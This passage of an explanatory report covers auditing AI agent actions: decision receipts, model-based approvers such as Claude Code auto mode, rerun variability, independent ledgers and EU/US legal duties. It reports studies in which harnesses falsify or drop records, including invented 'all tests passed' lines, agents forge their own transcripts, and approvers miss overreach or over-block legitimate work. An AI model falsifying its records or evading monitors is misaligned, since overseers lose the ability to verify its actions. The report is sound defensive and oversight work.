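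Replaying a decision tests whether it follows from the recorded inputs, but does not test whether those inputs were true. If the gateway had misread the supplier register and recorded the wrong date, replaying the policy would repeat the mistake, and only the comparison with the register at step 4 would reveal it. Kaul and colleagues also assume that the decision-making component and its keys are secure, and they have not yet published test results.

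### When the decision and the outcome differ

Even a perfect replay cannot show whether the decision took effect. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared approvals and refusals with what happened next. They ran 59 publicly shared workflows from n8n, a task-automation tool, and four carried out the action after a person chose "Reject". Three never checked the person's answer. The fourth followed its rejection path but wrote "Approved" in the status field.

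The opposite failure was more common in tests of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. When a workflow resumed after a pause, 336 of 672 approved actions never ran, although the software had saved the approvals. None of the 672 refused actions ran. The tests reused 42 proposed actions in different configurations, so the 50% figure reflects a specific bug more than a typical failure rate. Repairing the scheduling code let all 672 approved actions run.

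One of their banking tests resembles the supplier payment. A person approved a transfer on condition that the account kept a minimum balance. Another payment then cleared and used up the spare money, but the agent made the transfer anyway in all four cases with each of three models. A replay based on the balance at the time of approval would not reveal the error. When a condition can change, the transfer service needs to check it again immediately before acting and record the new value.

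### When the authorising component is a model

Many authorising components are now models themselves. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides whether the agent's riskier actions may run. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review.

The case for automated approval is that people are poor at reviewing permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their normal permission requests. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which supports the concern about approval fatigue. But Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were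 not working on their own projects.

Auto mode does less well on subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of comparable synthetic cases. They acknowledge that the reviewer gives up determinism for flexibility, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

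Anthropic and OpenAI both keep the agent's private reasoning from the approver. Anthropic's approver reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tools' results, the approver performed worse on those real cases. This is some of the best evidence that an approver can do without the agent's explanation, though the set of cases is small and the test doesn't separate the effect of the messages from that of the results. OpenAI's Codex reviewer also reads the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, according to *Auto-review*. A receipt for either system can therefore omit the agent's reasoning trace without losing an input to the decision.

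The receipt needs much more about the approver than it would for a set of rules:

- the exact model version, the provider and settings such as the limit on reasoning
- the full instructions, including any rules that the company added
- everything the model read, in the form in which it read it
- the results of any lookups it made
- its verdict, stated reason and any confidence score, for every call that contributed to the decision

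To replay a decision, a checker needs the evidence the approver saw as well as the command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another it deletes the source code, because a file in the project defines what the command does. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox and gives the approver a short report of the effects. On a set of tasks with harm hidden inside ordinary tools, the rate of harmful outcomes was 7.8% with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. A receipt with only the command and the verdict would leave out the evidence that reduced the harm. The report in the paper's worked example is 3.4 kilobytes, so storing it is practical.

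### Why a rerun may give a different answer

A model normally picks each word partly at random. Setting its "temperature" to zero makes it always choose the likeliest word, but this doesn't guarantee the same answer every time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can change the total slightly. Providers process many customers' requests together, and which requests are grouped can affect that order. If two answers are almost equally likely, that change can switch the verdict.

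Researchers have measured this mostly on models that grade other models' answers.

| Source | What the researchers repeated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) | Same questions at temperature zero | 2.8% of verdicts changed for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini |
| *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) | Same open model and prompts through two hosting routes | 62 of 279 verdicts differed |
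| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) | 774 cases judged eight times each by Claude Opus 4.8 | All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases |
| *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) | 50 comparisons sent twice to each of five specialised decision models | Same choice every time for four models and 96% of the time for the fifth |

Because hosting routes differ so much, a receipt should record the provider as well as the model. An approver's decisions can also vary between runs. In *Parallax* (2026), a model that evaluates agents' actions blocked four commands in one run of 50 legitimate actions and none in another, which the paper attributes to chance variation.

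If a rule-based gateway recorded "allow" and the replay returns "deny", something is wrong, but the same mismatch from a model may be normal variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends at least five reruns for published model rankings, and the same number is a sensible minimum here. If the model allowed this payment at least half the time, the chance of five denials in a row would be at most 1 in 32, so if all five reruns return "deny", the recorded approval was probably unusual for that model. The approval could still be genuine, which only the signed record of the original output can show.

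Companies that run their own models can reduce the variation. *Instability Floors* (2026) found that it disappeared at temperature zero for three of four local models, and describes software that removes the effect of batching but runs more slowly. Outsiders may be unable to rerun a commercial approver. *Ajar* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't offer auto mode's approver separately, so the researchers had to test it inside Claude Code. They also found that the approver allowed every call when the instruction to make the call was in the user's message instead of the system's instructions, so the record must preserve where each piece of text appeared. OpenAI publishes the policy text for Auto-review, but companies can customise it, so the receipt still needs a digest of the version in use.

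A company can limit the problem by using a model only where rules are not enough. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), ordinary code checks every call and a model examines only those that the code flags. The payments gateway could check the amount and the verification date with rules, and use a model only to judge whether an invoice looks like a duplicate. The receipt should then show which component made each part of the decision. Unclear cases can go to a person. *The Agent Knew* (2026) found that a model blocked legitimate work when it was told to deny such cases, but not when it could refer them to a person, which it did for 25% of requests.

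### Whether the approver should disclose its grounds

A receipt can omit the agent's reasons because they do not give the agent authority. The approver's judgement does authorise the action, so the case for disclosing the grounds for that judgement is much stronger. The policy, the inputs and a reason code are enough to reconstruct those grounds for a decision under version 7, but not for a model's decision, because the same instructions and inputs could have produced the opposite verdict. The company should therefore record the approver's stated reason and show it to the auditor by default.

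In most of the mistaken approvals that Anthropic examined, its approver had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. A reviewer can spot this error immediately if the stated reason identifies the message that the approver took as consent, but not if the receipt records only "allow".

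A language model wrote the stated reason, so it may not reflect why the model made the decision. Like the agent's claims in Zhu and Wang's system, the reason should therefore give facts a reviewer can check, such as "supplier verified on 28 August, invoice not on the paid list". The approver's longer reasoning trace raises the same privacy and reliability questions as the agent's, so the company can seal it in the same way.

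Letting an auditor read the reason for a refusal later adds little to the risk that an attacker could use it to reword the request. Both products already return the reason to the agent, and both limit repeated attempts. Codex, for example, stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row.

Many approvals have no stated reason. Auto mode first runs a check in which its model outputs yes or no without reasoning, and runs a second check with reasoning only if the first answer is to block. Most of the actions it allows therefore leave only a verdict. An explanation that the company requested months later would be new text, not a record of the decision. A company that wants reasons for approving large payments has to make the approver write them before the money moves, which adds delay.

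## Missing and false records, and the need for a second writer

The checks on receipt r-1041 cannot detect a missing receipt. If the payables agent had reached the bank by another route, the gateway would have made no decision and written no receipt, and an auditor who read every receipt would have found them all in order. A harness can also omit an action from its log or add one that never happened.

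One response is to record more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected, as well as tool calls and outcomes. This helps an investigator understand the actions in the log, but not find the ones that are missing. Nian and colleagues measure coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, separately from fidelity, which is whether each recorded action has enough detail for a reviewer to reconstruct it. A reasoning trace adds detail, but who writes the record arguably matters more, because if the same software writes the trace and the log, a reviewer who doubts one has no better reason to believe the other.

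### One claim about March, in five states of evidence

Zhao develops this position through a hypothetical case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that a person approves every external email. Nobody can check that statement until it specifies the policy, the period, the records that would settle it and who writes each record. The checkable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant identifying the recipient and the attachment's digest before the email is sent.

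Three logs can help check the claim that every email complied with P-7. The agent writes the first. The authorisation server writes the second, which lists the grants it issued. The mail gateway writes the third, which lists deliveries, and computes its own digest of each attachment. The records contradict the claim if they establish that any email broke P-7. They support it if they show that the logs captured every email and that each one complied. Otherwise, the records can't settle the claim.

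| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which let it email any address and include an approval step | Claim undecidable |
| B | Email tx-19: grant approved at 10:02:11, delivery at 10:02:15, same recipient and digest in all three logs | Email complied |
| C | Email tx-23: a click in the agent's chat interface, a delivery to an outside address, and no grant in a complete log | Email broke P-7, so claim contradicted |
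| D | Email tx-31: the agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is missing | Email undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | Fourth email undecidable |

The settings in state A show what the agent could do in March, not what it did.

Email tx-23 is a violation because the server's log is complete for the whole period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains no grant. A click does not count as one. The verdict does not establish what the person who clicked intended.

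A missing grant proves much less for tx-31, because a storage migration lost the server's log for that hour. The grant may have existed, so an auditor who reported a violation would be guessing. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. Otherwise, a firm could benefit from losing a log that would have shown a violation.

In state E, the agent's log has a valid signature and an intact hash chain but no entry for the fourth email. The agent may have sent the email by a route that the log does not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no matching grant, so the email broke P-7 if the agent sent it and falls outside the claim if a person did. The firm could settle such cases in future by having the gateway record which program sends each email.

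Financial auditors distinguish occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened, from completeness, which means that every event was recorded. An auditor tests occurrence by tracing the agent's entries to the gateway's deliveries, and completeness by tracing the deliveries back to the agent's entries, which is the only one of the two tests that reveals the fourth email.

### Why the agent's own log cannot establish compliance

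Zhao also proves that no amount of care in reading the agent's log would solve this. The proof rests on a simple model:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave actions out but never adds actions it did not take.
- Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
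- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A complete log has every event of its kind for the period.

A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Suppose the agent sent emails *a* and *b* in March, each with a valid grant, and logged both. The claim is true.
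2. Now suppose it also sent email *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. The claim is false.
3. The agent's log is the same in both histories. So are its signatures and hash chain, because the software computes them from the same two entries.
4. A rule that reads only this log must therefore return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, which leaves "undecidable".

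The same argument applies whenever an extra violation could have happened without changing any independent record. A checkpoint held by an outside party doesn't help, because it preserves the same two entries. Reasoning traces don't help either, since a harness that omits email *c* can also omit the reasoning that led to it. The gateway's log would help because it would list *c*.

Proving a violation is much easier than proving compliance. One email and a complete log of grants are enough to contradict the March claim, even if many other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires records that would have revealed any violation. If the gateway had delivered 200 of the agent's emails in March and the auditor had matched 199 of them to grants, the claim would still lack support. Matching all 200 would be enough only if no email could leave the firm without passing through the gateway.

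The assumption that the audited party never invents entries is generous. Dropping it would not make the agent's log more conclusive, because even more sequences of events could then have produced the same log. It would weaken the finding on tx-23, where the agent's own entry shows that the agent, not a person using the same account, sent the email. That entry is still fairly credible, since a firm has little reason to invent a breach of its own policy. Zhao has not tested the method on real records.

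### Why signing the log is not enough

Many designers would reply that a signed, tamper-evident log is enough. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes one of the most thorough logs of this kind. The recorder chains an agent's actions together, groups them into Merkle trees and publishes a digest of each group on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 actions. In tests on a log of 10,000 events, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork (showing different histories to different people).

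Even so, the system explicitly does not aim for completeness, so an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. The recorder also cannot guarantee that entries are true once an attacker has taken over the machine that writes them. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) finds this limit in signed action records generally.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) claims completeness for a signed ledger of authorisation decisions. It sensibly requires each export to be labelled with the period it covers and whether it is complete, with "no" as the answer if the software cannot determine this. A customer can then find out whether an export left out ledger entries. But even a complete export would lack any action that was never recorded in the ledger.

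Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. An operator could then no longer switch off the recording unnoticed, although a stolen key could still defeat the proof. Signatures still help protect logs against later edits, so a second writer should sign its own log too.

### What happens when a harness writes a false record

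Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HEARSAY*, tested these problems on working software. They first had a language model examine 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an append-only log that the framework itself writes, and the other 13 had no such log. The model had to cite the code behind each verdict, and a second model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16.

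Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to Aider, a coding harness, and made Aider falsify its records as it ran. In 14 runs, Aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check, because the chain protected whatever the harness had written.

Records can also be wrong without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several together, SWE-agent refuses them, asks for one, and records neither the original reply nor the refusal. For this and a few other reasons, its records omitted 37 of 412 tool calls. The omissions affected 19 of 28 runs, and the records of those runs all looked complete.

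Agents may be able to change their own records too. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that three command-line agents keep their transcripts in files that their own tools can modify. All three loaded a forged record when they resumed a session.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked three models and a panel of people whether each record had been changed. They used only subtle alterations, which a strong model could not reliably pick out even when shown the original.

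| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but raised by far the most false alarms. If 10 records in 100 were false, it would flag eight or nine of the false ones and about 38 sound ones. Sonnet would flag about five of the false records and four or five sound ones.

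Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Sonnet doubted all 14 records with the invented sentence but only seven of the 14 with a missing reply. It doubted honest records almost as often (five of 13). But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

The models also overestimated how well the records supported their answers. Each had to label which of the passages it cited rested on something other than the agent's own words, and the share they labelled this way was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. This is a particular risk with reasoning traces, because a fluent account of why a payment was correct can be mistaken for evidence that it was correct.

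The records are still useful. In 74% to 91% of runs, the models correctly named the fault the agent was meant to fix when they had the record. With only the final code, they did so in 17% of runs or fewer.

### A ledger kept outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues recorded both from outside, in a ledger the harness could not write to. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply, while separate monitoring logged each program that started and each file that changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's own record, treating events missing from the record as omissions and entries found only in the record as inventions or rewrites.

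In the cleanest test, GPT-5.5 ran three harnesses 84 times under comparison rules that the researchers had fixed beforehand. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations:

- 19 of 19 inventions
- 16 of 17 rewrites
- 29 of 30 omissions

The software raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing items in 15 of them, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls. When the researchers compared records with the ledger from a different run, the software flagged every one, so the rules were not simply too lax to flag anything.

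In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions written in advance. Most of these false alarms came from harmless quirks, such as a final tool result that never went back to the model. The researchers cut the number to one by adding exemptions after they had read the records. A company would probably need to adjust the exemptions in a similar way for each new harness.

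Recording only the model's traffic would not have been enough. In another experiment, the harness changed failed test results into passes before they reached the model or the record, so both accounts contained the same false results. Outside monitoring exposed all 11 of them because it had recorded that the test program exited with an error. Similarly, a payment harness could report to the agent that the bank had accepted a transfer when the bank had refused it, and only a record from the bank's side would reveal this.

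Dai and colleagues also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to write 100 inventions that would slip through. The rules caught all 65 that used new text but missed the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers tightened the rules. The tighter version caught all 50 in the second round but also raised a few false alarms on one harness.

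The proxy added about a millisecond to each call, and the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. All the runs were coding tasks of seven minutes or less, so the results may not carry over to longer work.

A ledger like this can show that the model wrote the reasoning trace the harness stored, but not that the trace faithfully reflects the model's reasoning. If the provider returns only a summary, the ledger can confirm only the summary.

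### Who could keep the second record

Whether a writer counts as independent depends on who is under suspicion. In Zhao's case, other teams at the same firm run the authorisation server and the mail gateway. Their records are enough to check the agent and the team that runs it. A customer who distrusts the whole firm needs a record from outside, such as one from the recipient's mail server. The payments gateway counts as a second writer when checking the payables agent, but not when checking the company that owns both.

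| Second writer | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mail or payments gateway | Every action that passes through it | Actions that take another route |
| Authorisation server | Which grants existed and who approved them | Whether the agent used them |
| Payment recipient or other outside service | What it received | Refused requests that never reached it |
| Model provider | What the harness sent to the model and what came back | What the agent's tools then did |

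The model provider's copy is useful because the company running the agent cannot edit it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls, so a company cannot rely on this backup being complete. The provider may also have its own interests to protect if a dispute concerns its model's behaviour.

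*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt for the request it received, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The owner's encryption key is part of the signed token that the agent presents, so the agent cannot substitute a different key. A receipt is smaller than half a kilobyte and takes about half a millisecond to create.

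No service had adopted the system when Figuera described it in May 2026, because services gain nothing from issuing receipts. One suggested incentive is for payment networks to settle only with services that issue them. Payments are probably the easiest place to start, since banks already keep statements and need only add an identifier that links each transfer to its receipt. A second writer is harder to find for an action that never leaves the company, such as deleting a file on its own server. The best candidate in that case may be monitoring that a separate team controls.

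### How bypass and collusion defeat it

A second writer records only what reaches it. If an agent avoids every service that issues receipts, the owner sees an empty log and cannot tell whether the agent was idle. Figuera suggests having chosen services send regular signals, so that a gap looks suspicious, but an operator could block those signals. Closing the routes that bypass the second writer is more reliable. Dai and colleagues ran the harnesses on an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. A company can do much the same for payments by giving the bank credentials only to the gateway.

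The second record can also be incomplete. If a public log holds 20 receipts for an agent and the log's operator returns only ten, all ten will pass every check. The owner can guard against this by downloading the entire log or by having services publish to several independent logs. Outside checkpoints also limit what a dishonest writer can remove later, as Zhou's deletion test showed.

Collusion is harder to stop. A service that cooperates with the agent's operator can sign false receipts. If a real transaction would have involved several services, a receipt from only one of them is suspicious but not conclusive. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who collude across every role. A second record is therefore most useful when the two writers have opposing interests, as a buyer and a seller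 usually do, and it adds little when the same administrator can edit both.

### The privacy cost of a second record

A second record gives attackers another copy to steal and lets another organisation see what the agent does. Encryption hides the contents of Figuera's receipts, but the public log still shows which service signed each one and links all the receipts issued under the same token. If one of those services were a clinic, an observer could see how often the agent contacted it.

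The identifier that lets an auditor connect an agent's actions across companies can also let those companies track the agent's user. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the shared one so that only the auditor can read it. They also suggest logging digests instead of content, though an entry would still reveal that an interaction took place.

Zhao advises that a second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For policy P-7, the gateway needs the recipient, the attachment's digest, the time and the program that sent the email, but not the message itself. The ledger Dai and colleagues built is far more intrusive, because it stores everything that passes between the harness and the model, including any customer data in the prompts. The gateway's fields are enough for a firm that only needs to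 know whether an unapproved email went out, but the firm would need the full traffic to find out whether a harness has altered the agent's own words.

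## What the law requires a record to explain

Some laws require a company only to keep a log of events, while others give the person affected a right to reasons. The EU AI Act, EU data protection law and US credit law do not expressly require an agent's reasoning trace, though a regulator may be able to obtain one that a company has kept.

### Event logs under the AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, and it has no separate logging rules for agents. High-risk systems fall under either Annex III, which lists uses such as screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness, or Annex I, which lists product laws such as those on medical devices. Paying a supplier is in neither annex, so the payables agent and receipt r-1041 fall outside these duties. An agent that decides which individual customers may buy on credit would probably be covered.

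*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, includes agentic AI in a list of technology codes. The codes describe which systems an assessment body is competent to assess, so the listing does not make an agent high-risk. Even a system with an Annex III use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, but the provider must document its assessment of the risk.

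Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's official online copy, *Article 12*, lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Logs for this use must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

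For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not list specific events to log, and it does not mention the grounds for a decision, the policy version or the model's reasoning. Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A firm could comply and still be unable to show that a person approved every external email.

Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that runs a bought-in lending agent on its own servers may therefore hold all the logs and the provider none. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that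 financial services law already requires.

Six months is only a minimum, and the period must suit the system's purpose. Data protection law can also change it.

### When the duties start

None of these logging duties applies yet. The July amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where few of the Act's articles apply directly. The European Commission must add matching requirements, including those on logs, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

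Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A private lender's agent could therefore remain exempt for years. However, few agents go that long without changes, and replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant design change.

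### The unfinished logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail that Article 12 leaves out. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it benefit from a presumption that they comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Two standards on logging are in preparation:

- **ISO/IEC 24970** is an international standard on logging in AI systems. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from Germany's standards body, gives the text a 2026 date but still lists the European version as a final draft.
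- **prEN 18229-1** is a European draft written with the AI Act in mind, and it builds on the international text. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and remains unpublished. The listing gives a publication date of 30 May 2027.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A reviewer can often check both without knowing why the agent proposed an action.

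The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, which could cover a permission that expires unused. Where harm would be irreversible, companies would have to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which may take much longer than six months. Both provisions could still change.

### Who can demand an explanation under Article 86

Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision demand an explanation if a deployer relied on the output of an Annex III system and the decision had legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also consider that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems.

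Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. If an agent recommended refusing a loan and a bank employee agreed, the bank would have to explain how the recommendation contributed to the refusal and what the refusal was based on. The article does not mention the model's internal reasoning. BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

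The start date of Article 86 is unclear. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027, and the exemption for existing systems covers the whole Act, so a deployer could argue that nobody can use the right yet. A person refused today has a stronger claim under data protection law, which Article 86 only supplements.

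### What a person must be told about an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that significantly affect them and that software makes without real human involvement. In 2023 the EU's top court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws heavily on it. The right may therefore also apply when an agent only makes recommendations.

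In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union explains what the person must receive. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

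The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. By the same logic, a reasoning trace thousands of words long probably would not be enough either.

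The words "actually applied" also rule out an account that only sounds plausible. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how its actual assessment reached its result and why that result differed from the score it had sent to CK. A company would face the same problem if a model wrote an explanation afterwards that did not match how the decision was made.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how much different data would have changed the result. Suppose a lending policy requires a monthly income of 2,000 euros and an applicant earns 1,850. The lender can replay the policy with other incomes and tell the applicant that 2,000 would have been enough. If a model made the decision, the lender would have to rerun it several times at each income. It might find that the model approves the application in 3 of 20 runs at 1,850 euros and in 17 of 20 at 2,000. These results would show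 that income mattered but would not give the applicant a firm threshold.

### How the court weighs trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data.

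The weighing must be done case by case. The court therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a general rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Protecting a secret may justify withholding some of the information, but should not lead to refusing all of it. Sealed records suit this procedure well, because a company can open one for the authority without publishing it.

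Keeping a reasoning trace can also create legal obligations. The GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain any information they need for their work, which could include a stored trace. It also gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. A trace that discusses a named applicant's income probably contains such data, so the applicant may be entitled to those passages, subject to the rights of others. Neither rule requires a company to create a trace.

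### The reasons a US lender must give

US law has dealt with a narrower version of this problem since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to request them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

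The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The US duty is therefore lighter than the EU duty in Dun & Bradstreet, where the company had to explain how it used the data.

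These rules are a useful test of reason codes. Farley's example code "policy_block" would be no use in a credit refusal, because the applicant would learn only that some internal rule applied. Hasbini's single generic code, which hides the condition that failed, would not work either. A code such as "INCOME_INSUFFICIENT" could go almost directly into the notice if income was a principal reason for the refusal.

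The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender must give reasons even if its algorithm is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that a lender cannot pick the nearest reason from the Bureau's sample form if that was not the real reason. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check a circular's status before relying on it. The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, which impose the duty to give reasons.

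Regulation B also requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the reasons for refusal for 25 months, about four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

### An older answer from administrative law

Long before AI, US courts had to decide whether someone challenging a decision may examine the decision-maker's thinking. The rules they developed apply to government agencies, not private companies, but they separate reasons from grounds much as a decision receipt does.

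In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), businesses at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum rates that the secretary of agriculture had set for their services. Their lawyers questioned him at length about how he had reached his decision, including how much of the evidence he had studied and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned this way. Courts do not probe a judge's mental processes, and the Supreme Court thought an official making this kind of decision deserved the same respect.

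*SEC v. Chenery* (1943) limits what the agency can argue in return. The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from converting shares they had bought during a reorganisation into shares in the new company. It based its order on principles from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order, and refused to uphold it on grounds the agency had not relied on at the time. The agency reconsidered, reached the same result for different reasons, and won in 1947.

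A private company could adopt the same pair of rules for its gateway. Suppose the gateway refuses to pay supplier 3310 because the supplier's verification is too old, and the verification date turns out to be wrong. The company could not then defend the refusal by adding that the invoice looked suspicious. It would have to make a new decision on that ground and issue a new receipt. The original receipt makes this rule enforceable because it records the grounds before any dispute begins.

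Courts may look past the protection in *Morgan* if there is a strong showing of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered evidence of how the commerce secretary had decided to add a citizenship question to the census, and concluded that his stated reason, enforcing voting rights law, was contrived. A company could similarly open a sealed trace when other evidence suggests that the recorded grounds are false.

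### Where the comparison fails

Several differences between officials and AI agents weaken the case for applying Morgan's protection to reasoning traces. The secretary of agriculture had to reconstruct his thinking from memory. A company can store a model's text as the model writes it, so an investigator can read it years later without taking up an official's time. Investigators can also rerun a model with altered evidence, which nobody can do with an official. And courts don't owe a private company's agent the respect they owe another branch of government.

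But a stored trace can omit the influence that changed the model's answer, as experiments with planted hints showed, so it is not a record of the model's mental process. It is more like an official's working papers than the official's thoughts. Agencies can store drafts and internal memos too, but US law often protects them from disclosure because officials might write less frankly if they expected outsiders to read them. Models can also become less frank when developers penalise what they write in their reasoning. The comparison therefore favours storing traces under controlled access over publishing them.

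### Which duties a receipt can meet

Whether a receipt is enough depends on the duty and on whether rules or a model made the decision.

| Duty | What a good receipt supplies | What the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | Each decision, including refusals | Other events, such as errors and changes in performance |
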